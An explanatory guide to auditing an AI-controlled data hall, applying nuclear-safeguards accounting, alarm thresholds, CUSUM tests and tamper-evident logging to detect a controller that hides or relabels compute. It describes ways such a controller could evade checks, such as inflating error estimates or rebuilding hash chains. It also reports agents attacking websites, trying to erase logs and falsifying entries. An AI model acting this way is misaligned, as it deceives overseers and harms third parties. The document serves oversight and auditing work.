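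The IAEA expects MUF to be zero when an area holds countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, and treats any other value as a sign of a problem, such as an accounting mistake. When a plant handles powders or liquids in bulk, inspectors expect a non-zero MUF because of measurement error and the nature of the process. The data hall has both kinds of account. A count of 1,024 accelerators instead of 1,025 needs an explanation, but a 1 MWh discrepancy in electricity, which is a bulk quantity, may only reflect measurement error.

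The glossary also lists the standard error that a well-run plant should achieve, as a share of the material it handles. The value is 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel, 1% for recovering plutonium from used fuel and 25% for a separate waste store. The hall's 1.34 MWh is about 0.6% of its electricity, which is within the range of ordinary nuclear plants.

At a large site, even a small percentage error can be a large amount. A plant that recovers 1,000 kg of plutonium in a period would have a standard error of 10 kg, and inspectors treat 8 kg as enough for a possible bomb. Similarly, a data hall ten times the size of the example, with the same percentage errors, would have a standard error of about 13 MWh, so nobody could find 25 hidden accelerators from its total. This is a strong reason to calculate separate balances for small parts of a large site.

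Inspectors also take their own measurements, because an operator's figures can balance and still be false. The IAEA distinguishes two ways of concealing a removal:

- In "diversion into MUF", the accounts reflect the removal, so the missing amount appears in MUF, where it might pass for measurement error.
- In "diversion into D", the accounts still list the missing material as present, so MUF gives no sign of it. An inspector can find it only by measuring the containers and comparing the results with the declared values. D stands for the difference between the operator's figures and the inspector's, projected from the sampled containers to the whole stock.

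Case 1 resembles diversion into MUF because the 4.2 MWh appears as a discrepancy. If the controller had instead reported 46.2 MWh of cooling, the uses would add up to 222.6 MWh and the discrepancy would be zero. The auditor would then need the separate meter on the cooling feed, which would read 42 MWh. With a 1% error on each figure, the 4.2 MWh difference has a standard error of about 0.62 MWh, so it is nearly seven standard errors from zero. In the site-wide balance, 4.2 MWh is only about three standard errors. The direct comparison is more sensitive because it excludes the errors in the computing and loss figures.

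After finding a difference like this, the auditor can recalculate the balance using the measured 42 MWh instead of the reported figure, which makes the discrepancy 4.2 MWh again. The IAEA does the equivalent calculation and calls the result the inspector's estimate of MUF. It also compares the amount reported as shipped from one site with the amount measured on arrival at the next. The data hall's electricity supplier is the equivalent of the shipper, so the auditor can compare the supplier's bill with the separate meter on the feed.

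The IAEA warns particularly about entries for losses and discarded material. If nobody verifies these entries, an operator can use them to set MUF to any value it wants. Electrical losses are the closest equivalent in the hall, which is another reason to measure them.

### Choosing the alarm level

The auditor has to decide how large a discrepancy should trigger an investigation. A low alarm level catches more false reports but also raises more alarms over correct ones. These are the results for the data hall, counting only positive discrepancies:

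| Alarm level | False-alarm rate | False alarms if the auditor tests weekly | Chance of detecting 4.2 MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 MWh | 5% | 2 or 3 a year | 93% |
| 3.1 MWh | 1% | 1 every 2 years | 79% |
| 4.0 MWh (three standard errors) | 0.13% | 1 every 14 years | 56% |

In the first row, the diversion of 4.2 MWh exceeds the alarm level of 2.2 MWh by 1.5 standard errors. The auditor misses the diversion only if measurement error lowers the discrepancy by more than that, which happens in about 7% of weeks, so the detection probability is about 93%. At an alarm level of 4.0 MWh, the gap is only 0.2 MWh, and the auditor misses the diversion in almost half of all weeks.

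The IAEA sets its false-alarm rate before running a test and generally keeps it low (its example is 1%). A false alarm at a nuclear plant is a mistaken finding that material is missing. In a data hall, the first response to an alarm might be an hour of checking meter settings, so a 5% rate is easier to justify.

The alarm level also affects how much a week without an alarm should reassure the auditor. The earlier calculation of the auditor's odds assumed a 95% chance of agreement with a correct report and a 5% chance with a false one. With an alarm at 2.2 MWh, those chances are 95% and about 7%, so a week without an alarm raises odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the report to about 128 to 1. With an alarm at 4.0 MWh, it raises them only to about 20 to 1.

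All of these probabilities depend on the standard error being right. If it were really 2 MWh instead of 1.34, an alarm level of 2.2 MWh would give false alarms in about 14% of weeks. Overestimating the standard error would make discrepancies harder to detect, which could benefit an operator. Suppose the controller supplied the error estimates and claimed that its losses were uncertain by 30% instead of 10%, raising the apparent combined standard error to about 2.7 MWh. An auditor who accepted that figure and aimed for 5% false alarms would set the alarm at about 4.5 MWh. With the real errors unchanged, the chance of detecting case 1 would fall from 93% to about 41%.

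The auditor should therefore estimate the errors independently. IAEA inspectors watch operators calibrate their equipment. They give the operators reference samples to measure and send other samples for laboratory analysis. The agency also estimates errors from past inspections by comparing operator and inspector measurements of the same items. An auditor of the hall could do something similar with several months of paired meter readings. The auditor should keep unusual weeks in that data unless they have a clear explanation, because removing them makes the errors look smaller than they are.

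Even a well-estimated standard error covers only measurement error. The IAEA excludes mistakes such as miscopied figures, which a controller that writes its own accounts can also make. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* describes AccountingBench, a test that the New York company Penrose Labs built from a year of a real software company's financial data. The test measured how well popular language models could close the company's books, with a human accountant as the baseline. The article treats the results as evidence that such models are not suited to accurate accounting. Newer models may do better, but an auditor should still check whether an ordinary bookkeeping mistake explains a discrepancy.

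### Diversion too small for a weekly test

If only 5 of the 25 accelerators were secretly running, they would use 0.84 MWh a week, which is well below one standard error. A weekly alarm set at 2.2 MWh would go off in about 15% of weeks, compared with 5% if the report were correct. It would take many weeks of alarm records to tell secret use from a correct report.

The simplest remedy is to add the weekly discrepancies together, as the IAEA does with its cumulative MUF. After n weeks, the missing energy has grown to 0.84 × n MWh. If each week's errors are independent of the last, they partly cancel, and the standard error of the total grows only with the square root of n:

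standard error after n weeks = 1.34 × √n

The missing energy reaches three standard errors after about 23 weeks, when the five accelerators have used 19.3 MWh and the standard error is 6.4 MWh. Even then, the chance of an alarm is only about one-half, because random error is equally likely to put the total above or below the alarm level.

Errors in measuring stock mostly cancel out in a running total of weekly discrepancies, because each week's closing stock is also the next week's opening stock. A battery reading that is 0.05 MWh too high lowers one week's discrepancy and raises the next week's by the same amount.

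A running total works less well when the diversion starts late, because it carries the random errors of every earlier week. If the five accelerators started up after 100 honest weeks, the total would need about 60 more weeks to reach three standard errors. The CUSUM test, short for cumulative sum, largely avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero. For the data hall, the weekly calculation would be:

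new total = old total + this week's discrepancy − 0.42 (or zero, if the result is negative)

The 0.42 MWh subtracted each week is half the weekly diversion that the auditor wants to detect. In weeks without diversion, the subtraction tends to bring the total back towards zero. With five accelerators running, the total rises by an average of 0.42 MWh a week. If the auditor sets the alarm at 6.7 MWh, a standard approximation gives one false alarm about every 220 weeks and detection after about 15 weeks on average. Testing each week separately, with the same false alarm rate, would take about 42 weeks to detect the diversion.

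*Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (2016) applies CUSUM to nuclear facilities. It notes that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case expected delay in detecting a diversion if the auditor knows exactly how the readings behave before and after the diversion begins. Auditors seldom know this, so the paper also considers versions that estimate it from data. The simplest fits a single bell curve to measurements of duration and power. The data came from a mixture of several distributions, so the paper also develops a version for mixtures. A data hall could have a similar problem if its errors are larger in weeks with heavy maintenance.

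None of these tests can correct for a constant meter bias. Suppose the feed meter always reads 0.4% low, which is within the limits of the class 0.5 meter described earlier. It would miss about 0.88 MWh every week, slightly more than the five accelerators use. The expected discrepancy would be just below zero, and adding up more weeks would never reveal the diversion. If the meter always read 0.4% high instead, the discrepancy would accumulate until a correct report appeared to hide a diversion.

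Even an auditor who knows the likely size of a bias may be unable to detect missing energy from the running total. Suppose the feed meter's 0.2% standard error comes entirely from a constant bias of unknown direction, while the other errors are random. The uncertainty from the bias then grows in proportion to the number of weeks, just as the missing energy does, so the missing energy never exceeds about 1.9 standard errors, however long the auditor waits.

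The IAEA notes that repeating a measurement reduces random error but not systematic error. Inspectors measure a known standard to estimate the systematic error and correct for it, but some unknown bias always remains. In the hall, the auditor could recalibrate the feed meter every four weeks against a different reference instrument. If the remaining bias changed independently each time, it would behave more like random error, and the running total would reach three standard errors after about 30 weeks. If the five accelerators were in a rack that the controller reports as off, a rack meter would reveal the discrepancy on the first day by reading 5 kW instead of zero.

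### Locating the wrong figure

A discrepancy in one balance shows that something is wrong but not which figure is responsible. Process plants have the same difficulty with their flow meters, and engineers deal with it through data reconciliation. They adjust all of the readings by the smallest amounts that make every balance hold exactly, allowing larger adjustments to less accurate readings. In mathematical terms, they minimise the sum of

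(adjusted value − reading)² ÷ (standard error of the reading)²

subject to the balances. A reading that needs an unusually large adjustment is probably faulty.

With only one balance, the method can't identify the faulty reading. Applied to case 1, it spreads the 4.2 MWh gap across all four figures, lowering the feed by 0.47 MWh and raising computing by 1.66, cooling by 0.41 and losses by 1.66. Computing and losses move most only because they had the largest uncertainties to start with. After adjusting for those uncertainties, all four figures are equally suspect. Tamhane and Mah (1985) point out the same limitation in *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks*, for a chemical unit with two pipes in and two out. When total flow was the only balance, all four flow readings received the same score.

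The auditor can find which figure is wrong by adding a second balance. In case 1, the 41 rack meters add up to 172.2 MWh. If each has an independent error of 1%, their sum has a standard error of only about 0.27 MWh. When the auditor replaces the reported computing figure with that sum, the discrepancy in the site balance is zero, so the feed, cooling and losses agree with one another. But the reported 168 MWh is 4.8 standard errors below the rack total. The computing figure is therefore wrong, and the reading from rack 41 accounts for the whole difference.

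That result depends on the rack meters having independent errors. If a single bad reference instrument had shifted all their readings by the same percentage, with a standard error of 1%, their sum would be uncertain by about 1.7 MWh. The gap would then be only 2.2 standard errors. The site balance is still useful alongside the rack meters because it includes equipment that draws power from the feed but is missing from the auditor's list of racks.

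More balances can also reveal errors that cancel in the total. In the chemical unit, total inflow and outflow differed by only about 0.6 standard errors, which would normally pass. Tamhane and Mah wrote a separate balance for each of the three chemicals in the pipes. Each balance also passed on its own, because errors in two of the flow readings roughly cancelled. But when they used the three balances together to adjust the readings, those two flows scored 2.73 and 2.62, above the alarm level of 2.49.

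Even several balances sometimes fail to show which of two readings is wrong. Tamhane and Mah also tested a model of an ammonia plant in which two hydrogen readings had identical scores of 3.92. Setting aside either one made the remaining readings consistent. However, leaving out the reading from further round the loop gave negative hydrogen flows in five pipes, which is impossible, while leaving out the feed pipe reading gave reasonable results throughout. The feed reading was therefore probably wrong, and the other measurements implied a flow of 98 moles per second instead of the recorded 89.

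The method can work with real plant data even with few instruments to compare. Han, Shah and colleagues applied it to the tanks of caustic solution at a pulp and paper company, where it correctly identified miscalibrated sensors from past records. They also quote an engineer who called balancing such tanks "a struggle even at the best of times". Their work, like that of Tamhane and Mah, deals with faulty instruments, so the method still needs some readings from independent meters when used against a dishonest controller.

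### When a false report balances

The auditor can also balance machine time. Accelerator-hours can't be stored, so there is no opening or closing stock, and the discrepancy in case 1 is the 4,200 hours missing from the report.

Scher and Thiergart propose a version of this for international agreements, called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, outsiders verify the entries, and the data centre then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. If a forbidden job needed 100,000 accelerator-hours, the 4,200 hours in case 1 would be far too few, but the same amount every week for 24 weeks would be enough. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that this argument is hard to make with most methods of identifying what chips are doing.

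In case 2, the feed meter reads 218.4 MWh and the reported uses add up to the same amount, so the expected discrepancy is zero. The rack meters add up to 168 MWh, and rack 41 reads zero. The four entries for machine time account for all 168,000 hours, even though 4,200 of the hours booked to project A were used for something else.

An alarm set at 2.2 MWh would still go off in 5% of weeks, but it would go off just as often if project A had received all its hours. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the expected running total would still be zero after a year, even though the relabelled work would exceed 200,000 accelerator-hours by then. Data reconciliation also fails because all the physical readings are correct.

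An auditor could find this misstatement with a balance only if it covered project A separately and used an independent figure for the machine time the project received. That figure has to come from job records and evidence of the work itself. If project A's own records showed 75,800 hours of work, the auditor could compare them with the 80,000 hours in the report, as inspectors compare a shipment with its receipt.

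## Keeping logs that reveal changes and gaps

Job records can show how many hours project A received, but only if nobody can rewrite them without being detected once the auditor starts asking questions. A tamper-evident log lets the auditor detect changes and deletions, though it doesn't prevent them.

The quality of the log also affects how well audits deter misuse. *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an economic model by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden in which an AI agent can take an unauthorised action and try to conceal it. In the model, more frequent audits deter some violations but encourage more thorough concealment of the rest, so random checks may deter misuse only if the evidence survives. This prediction is theoretical, but it suggests that an auditor should secure the records before paying for more checks.

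### Chaining three job records

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and almost any change to the data gives a different one. Anyone can calculate a hash because it needs no secret key, unlike the digital signatures on the meter readings.

In a hash chain, the computer calculates each record's hash from the record and the previous hash together. A toy formula shows how this works. Each use has a code number: 1 for project A, 2 for project B, 3 for maintenance and 4 for anything else. Then:

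hash = last four digits of 739 × (previous hash + accelerator-hours + code)

The first record has no previous hash, so the calculation starts from zero. Suppose the data hall logs three jobs:

| Record | Use | Accelerator-hours | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Project A | 612 | 739 × (0 + 612 + 1) = 453,007 | 3007 |
| 2 | Other | 245 | 739 × (3007 + 245 + 4) = 2,406,184 | 6184 |
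| 3 | Project B | 380 | 739 × (6184 + 380 + 2) = 4,852,274 | 2274 |

Somebody later changes record 2 from "other" to "project A", which is a small version of case 2. The auditor recalculates the record's hash and gets 3967, but the log contains 6184. If that person also replaces 6184 with 3967, record 3 stops matching, because its hash should now be 3911 but the log contains 2274. The edit passes only if that person recalculates every hash from record 2 to the end of the log.

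The toy formula is too weak for real use. Changing record 2 to 248 hours for project A would leave its hash at 6184, because 248 + 1 equals 245 + 4. Real logs use a function such as SHA-256, which produces a 32-byte hash. Nobody has publicly shown two different inputs that produce the same SHA-256 hash.

Even with a stronger hash, a controller that keeps the whole chain can change any record, recalculate the hashes from that point on and hand over a log with no mismatches. It knows the formula and has all the records, and an ordinary computer can hash a million short records in about a second. The auditor would notice only if they already had a copy of one of the replaced hashes.

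### Sending the latest hash to an outside party

The simplest remedy is to send the latest hash out of the facility at regular intervals, which is called anchoring. If the auditor received 2274 on Tuesday, a rebuilt chain that ends in 3911 will fail the check on Friday. Each hash depends on all the records before it, so each one covers the whole history up to that point.

Anchoring with one SHA-256 hash an hour produces only about 5.4 KB of data for the week, and the hashes can leave through a one-way link like the one for the meters. The hashes also keep the jobs confidential if the log adds a random number to each record. Without that number, someone could guess the contents of a short, predictable record and check the guess against the hash.

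The anchoring interval matters because the controller can still change any record made since the last anchored hash. The hall supplies 1,000 accelerator-hours every hour, so hourly anchoring leaves the records of about 1,000 accelerator-hours open to change at any time. Daily anchoring leaves up to 24,000 open to change, more than five times the misstatement in case 2.

The recipient has to be independent too. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes a log for AI agents, points out that an organisation that runs the log within its own systems still has to be trusted, even when nobody can delete entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) gives the example of CloudTrail, the logging service of Amazon's cloud business AWS. CloudTrail supplies hashes for checking its logs, but a customer who relies on them is trusting AWS, so they don't help in a dispute with AWS.

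Both papers propose anchoring to a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, so that nobody has to trust a single recipient. Another option is a timestamping service, which signs each hash together with the time it arrived. For one data hall, the auditor can simply keep the hashes, and the customers can keep copies in case they doubt the auditor.

### Keys that the logging machine destroys

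Anchoring leaves the most recent records exposed, but forward-secure keys can protect some of them. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a method for protecting a log when an attacker captures the machine that holds it. The attacker cannot read the entries written before the capture, and cannot change or destroy them undetected.

The part that protects against changes works roughly as follows:

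1. The auditor and the logging machine start with the same secret key.
2. The machine uses the key to calculate a code for the first entry.
3. It replaces the key with the key's own hash and erases the old key.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for every later entry.

Nobody knows a practical way to reverse a good hash function, so someone who takes over the machine at entry 500 finds that entry's key but cannot recover the keys for entries 1 to 499. The auditor still has the original key and can use it to compute every later key and check every code.

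From entry 500 onwards, the intruder can write anything. This is a serious limit when the suspected intruder is the controller. If the controller has run the logging machine since the first day, it has always had the first key and the method protects nothing. The method is useful only if the key is in a device that the controller can't read, such as a small sealed logger connected to the job scheduler. If the controller later gains access to that device, the entries written before then are still protected.

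*Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) notes that such schemes have practical drawbacks because they need careful key management and require the auditor to check the entries in order. Anyone who can check the codes with the shared key can also forge them, so it isn't safe to give the key to a customer who doesn't trust the auditor. In *BAF and FI-BAF*, Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2012) developed a scheme that the public can verify. They argue that a log on an unprotected machine needs to be append-only as well as forward-secure, so that an intruder can't forge or selectively delete earlier entries.

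### Finding one record among a million

A real log may be very long. If the controller records the state of each of the 1,000 accelerators in service every ten minutes, it writes 1,008,000 records in the week. To check one record in the middle of a chain, the auditor needs the hashes for all the records after it, which come to about 16 MB.

A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. The computer hashes each record, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this with the results until one hash remains, called the root. The root depends on every record, so the controller can send it to the auditor each hour in place of the latest hash in a chain.

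Suppose the auditor wants to confirm that record 3 is in a log of eight records. The controller supplies the record and an inclusion proof, which consists of three hashes: one for record 4, one for records 1 and 2 together, and one for records 5 to 8 together. The auditor hashes record 3 and combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn. The final hash should match the root.

Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. A tree with 20 levels can hold 1,048,576 records, so a proof for the week's log needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each.

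| What the auditor wants to check | Hash chain | Merkle tree |
|---|---|---|
| That a record halfway through a million is in the log | About 16 MB | 640 bytes |
| That the log has only grown since it held half a million records | About 16 MB | At most 672 bytes |

The check in the second row uses a consistency proof. Suppose the auditor received the root when the log had four records, and the log now has eight. The controller sends the combined hash of records 5 to 8, and the auditor combines it with the old root. The result should match the new root, but it would not if any of the first four records had changed.

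*Right to History* (2026) applies these methods to the actions of AI agents. It cites Crosby and Wallach as showing that a proof for a log of 80 million events takes only 3 KB. The hashes alone would take less than 1 KB, so their figure presumably includes other data.

The largest working example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the digital certificates that browsers use to recognise websites. According to the same paper, it now protects billions of certificates.

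Inclusion proofs don't reveal the other records, so the owner of project B can check its own entries without seeing project A's. Inclusion proofs also let the auditor choose which records to examine after the controller has committed to all of them.

However, the controller could keep two logs, one for the auditor and another for a customer, and each would pass its own checks. To rule this out, the auditor and the customer need to compare the roots they received, which they can do over the phone.

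Most of this technology is decades old. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system that signs the complete record of an AI agent's session, adds a trusted timestamp and enters it in a Merkle tree. According to the paper, the signing methods are established and the contribution is combining them for this purpose. An auditor of a data hall should also be able to use existing tools, and will probably spend more effort deciding who runs them.

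### Storage that refuses changes

A hash can expose a missing record but can't restore it. Write-once storage prevents data from being overwritten or deleted, either permanently or until a set date. Some optical discs and tapes work this way, and cloud companies offer similar protection through software.

How well a software lock protects the logs depends on its settings. Some services offer one mode in which an administrator with special permission can lift the lock, and a stricter mode in which nobody can lift it before a set date. The auditor should use the stricter mode and own the account. The weaker mode gives little protection if the controller has the administrator's password.

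Write-once storage also doesn't prevent someone from adding an altered copy of the log and presenting it as the original. The auditor needs the anchored hashes to tell which copy is the original.

### When the end of the log is missing

Numbering every record in sequence makes it easy to detect a deletion from the middle of a log. If someone deletes record 400,000, the numbers jump from 399,999 to 400,001, and renumbering the later records to hide the gap would change their hashes.

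Deleting records from the end of the log leaves no such gap. If the last 6,000 records disappear, the remaining records are still numbered correctly and their hashes all match. The auditor can detect the loss if they have a root from when the log was longer, but not if the records disappeared before the next hourly root went out.

To make gaps visible, the logger writes a heartbeat entry at a fixed interval, whether or not anything has happened. At one a minute, a week's log should contain 10,080 heartbeats. If it is 2.20 p.m. and the latest heartbeat is from 2.07 p.m., either the logger has stopped or somebody has removed the end of the log.

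AI agents have used heartbeats themselves. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an agent at OpenAI that posted regular messages to a board it shared with other agents. When the messages stopped, the other agents could tell that its computing environment had reset.

The logger needs to send each heartbeat, as soon as it writes it, to an outside collector, a computer that the controller can't reach. If somebody deletes an entry at the facility, the collector still has a copy. Without a collector, the controller could write all 10,080 heartbeats at once at the end of the week.

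Network faults and restarts can also cause missing heartbeats, so a gap doesn't prove tampering, but the auditor can calculate how much work it could conceal. In 13 minutes, all 1,025 accelerators together could supply about 222 accelerator-hours. Hiding 4,200 accelerator-hours entirely in gaps would require about four hours of gaps in the week, even if every accelerator did nothing else during them. The auditor can therefore tolerate a few short gaps, but should add up their lengths.

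### What hardware attestation adds

Someone could replace the logging program with one that leaves out certain jobs, and the log would still pass all of these checks. Hardware attestation, a signed statement from a security chip about the software that a computer has loaded, can help detect the replacement.

As the computer starts, each program calculates the hash of the next program before running it and passes the hash to the chip. The chip combines each hash with the value it already holds, which produces a hash chain of everything loaded. The auditor then sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the final value in the chain, so the controller can't reuse an old answer. The random number needs a separate route into the facility because the one-way link from the meters only carries data out.

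If the final value matches the expected one, the auditor has evidence that the machine started with the approved logging program. The chip can also withhold the logging key from any other program, which makes it harder for the controller to write its own entries.

This evidence depends on several assumptions:

- The manufacturer built the chip correctly, and nobody has extracted its signing key.
- The auditor knows the correct hash for the approved program and has good reason to trust its code.
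- Nobody has altered the program since it started. An attestation at 9 a.m. doesn't cover a flaw that someone exploits at 10.
- The information that reaches the program is genuine.

The last assumption is the hardest to justify in an AI-controlled facility. If the controller labels a job as project A, an approved logger will record it under project A even if the label is false.

Attestation can also help with two conflicting logs. *Right to History* describes attested append-only memory, a trusted component that lets a computer add to its history but not rewrite it. Researchers tested it in groups of computers that have to reach agreement even if some are faulty or dishonest. The memory raised the share of faulty or dishonest computers a group can tolerate from about one-third to one-half, and slowed the system by only about 4%.

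### Unchanged records can still be false or incomplete

All of these methods can show that a record hasn't changed since it was written, but not that it was true or that every event was recorded.

If the controller had booked the 245-hour job to project A from the start, the chain would have contained 3967 and 3911, and the auditor would have received 3911 on Tuesday. Every later check would have passed, although the record was false when the controller wrote it.

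In case 1, no job records exist for the 25 accelerators, so there is nothing to change or delete. The sequence numbers have no gap and the heartbeats arrive on time.

AI agents have both tried to change old log entries and written false new ones. The Straits Times reports in *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* that OpenAI has acknowledged that its models sometimes tried, unsuccessfully, to erase or modify their activity logs in internal tests. METR found small-scale falsified entries in about 7% of the agent records it reviewed.

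The auditor can make omissions harder by requiring an entry for every accelerator every ten minutes, including those that are off. In case 1, the controller would then have to write 25,200 entries stating that the accelerators in rack 41 were off. Each would contradict the rack meter, so the auditor would have specific false statements to investigate instead of missing records.

Another approach is to prevent work from starting until it has been logged. Certificate Transparency does something similar for websites. Major browsers reject a certificate that comes without evidence of logging, so an unlogged certificate is of little use. A data hall could have a separate device that lets a job start only after its log entry has reached the outside collector. But the hall couldn't start new jobs while the collector was down, and the device would have to control every way of starting a job.

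### Two sets of transcripts that turned out to be incomplete

A large set of records can easily be incomplete even when nobody has deleted anything to mislead investigators, as two investigations in 2026 showed. Both involved transcripts, which record what an AI agent did during one run.

The first followed an attack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during a security test and coordinated it on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to its offices to investigate. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion.

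The investigators also used a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, to test whether the transcripts were complete. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, but the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages concerning the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for missed matches, it estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

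The investigators returned on 15 and 16 August and received about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. OpenAI had selected the transcripts with a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, found a likely author for six more, and could not explain one. With a sample of this size, the true share that can be traced to an exact action is probably between 86% and 97%.

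METR concluded that it had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that these transcripts covered only a little over 90% of the activity. Many were missing a small part of the agent's run, often because the agent's computing environment had reset.

An auditor of the data hall could use the same method. Project B's owner should have its own list of the jobs it submitted, so the auditor can pick 100 of them and look for each in the controller's log. Unlike checking log entries, this can find jobs that have no entry, but it can't find work that is missing from both records. METR knew that agents had also communicated outside the board, although it judged these to be a small minority of the relevant messages. In case 1, the hidden work may not be on any customer's list, so the auditor has to rely on the rack meter.

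In the second investigation, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 30 July 2026). The company found three incidents in which a model had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April.

In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that the review had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The review had relied on an AI agent's search because there were many transcripts and Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Staff found the missing set in August while assembling transcripts for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

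Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic carried out this search itself, and METR has agreed to investigate independently.

The mistake was in deciding which runs belonged on the list. The transcript of the fourth incident existed throughout, and even a perfect hash chain over the 141,006 runs would not have exposed the mistake. An auditor should therefore ask how the operator chose the records and compare the number of records with an independent count. In the data hall, the auditor can use their own count of the accelerators.

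A setting can also stop records from being made. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both blocking and logging in some of Anthropic's safety filters. It affected around 133 million exchanges on the company's human-feedback platforms until April 2026. Reviewers would have had to go back to the raw transcripts to find the exchanges that should have been flagged. To catch such gaps, a data hall should log changes to its logging settings and require a separate heartbeat from each source of records, because a single heartbeat for the whole log would continue even if one source stopped recording.

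### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and major modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the organisation using the system. Each must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

These duties, postponed in 2026, take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

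Many facility controllers may fall outside these rules. The list includes AI that serves as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, and the Act's preamble gives fire alarm control systems in cloud computing centres as an example. A controller that could let a server room overheat might qualify, but one that only schedules jobs probably would not.

The Act lets the provider and the operator keep the logs themselves, and authorities can ask for access. The logging article doesn't mention hash chains or outside anchoring. A facility could therefore comply even if its controller held the only copy of the log and could rebuild it. An auditor who needs hourly hashes and an outside collector will have to get them written into the customer's contract or the facility's permit.

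## Checking what the resources were used for

Case 2 passes every check described so far, although 4,200 of project A's 80,000 accelerator-hours went to something else. To find those hours, the auditor has to compare individual records with the work they describe.

### Testing in both directions

The auditor can start with a record and look for the item it describes, or start with an item and look for its record. In a warehouse, the auditor could pick 20 entries from the stock list and look for those pallets on the shelves, then pick 20 pallets from the shelves and look for them on the list. Financial auditors call the first test vouching and the second tracing.

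| | Vouching (record to thing) | Tracing (thing to record) |
|---|---|---|
| Question in a warehouse | Is this listed pallet on its shelf? | Is this pallet on the list? |
| Question in the data hall | Did this job run, and for this project? | Does this running accelerator have a job record? |
| What it can find | Entries with nothing behind them or with a false purpose | Things with no entry |
| Where it helps | Case 2 | Case 1 |

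Tracing can find the 25 hidden accelerators in case 1, but vouching can't, because they have no job records. If the auditor checks a random accelerator at a random time, there is a 2.4% chance of finding one of the 25 running while the log lists it as off. About 122 such checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one, though a rack meter would reveal the hidden accelerators sooner. In case 2, every running accelerator has a job record, so tracing finds nothing missing.

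Tracing can also start from network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a design in which an outside party hashes and timestamps everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The operator must later show that its declared jobs correspond to that traffic, and traffic that matches no declared job suggests undeclared work. The method doesn't cover computers that the operator never declared. Cankaya, whose design uses the same idea, leaves open how much of the traffic an operator could explain. Some of it, such as remote logins, file transfers and scheduling messages, doesn't belong to any particular job.

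### Matching order, receipt and use

Many companies pay a supplier only after comparing the order, the delivery record and the invoice, a check known as three-way matching. To find out where goods went, an auditor can use the same method with the record of use in place of the invoice.

Suppose a plant orders 200 drums of solvent for one product, and the carrier's delivery note shows that 200 arrived. The controller's records list 180 drums as assigned to the product and 20 as still in the store, where the auditor counts 20. But the recipe takes four drums per batch and the plant shipped 42 batches, which needed only 168 drums. The other 12 may have been wasted, put into unfinished batches or used for something else.

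Comparing the records of what was ordered, received and used can reveal different problems. Goods that were ordered but never recorded at the gate may have been lost or diverted. Goods that arrived without an order may be for a purpose that nobody approved. Because the controller may write all three records itself, the auditor should get the order from the supplier and the receipt from the carrier, and estimate use from the finished product.

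A computing job has equivalents of all three: the project owner's request, the allocation of accelerators, and the output. If project A's owner requested 1,516 jobs and the log lists 1,600, then 84 jobs have no matching request.

### Asking the people who were to receive the work

The project owner may be the only person who can tell whether a job served the project. The auditor should contact the owner directly and ask what they requested and received before showing them the controller's figures, because people sometimes approve a figure without checking it. The owner's answer is weak evidence if they copied it from the controller's dashboard.

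Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees privately review the operator's declarations about projects they worked on. An employee who knows nothing about a violation may still notice that a declaration is wrong. Representatives of the operator and the auditor would supervise the review, but neither could see the employee's screen. The auditor would receive only a hash, which confirms that the employee saw the same declarations that the operator submitted elsewhere. Baker and colleagues are unsure whether this would work against an operator that limits what each employee knows and involves only loyal staff.

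### How many records to check

In case 2, project A has 1,600 job records of 50 accelerator-hours each, and 84 of them (5.25%) are false. The chance of drawing at least one false record in a random sample of n is:

chance = 1 − (1 − 0.0525)^n

A sample of 56 records gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, assuming the auditor recognises every false record in the sample. If the auditor recognises a false record only 80% of the time, the 0.0525 in the formula becomes 0.8 × 0.0525 = 0.042, and the auditor needs 70 records for the same chance.

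| Records checked | Detection probability if checks never miss | Detection probability if checks catch 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 35% |
| 20 | 66% | 58% |
| 40 | 88% | 82% |
| 56 | 95% | 91% |
| 70 | 98% | 95% |

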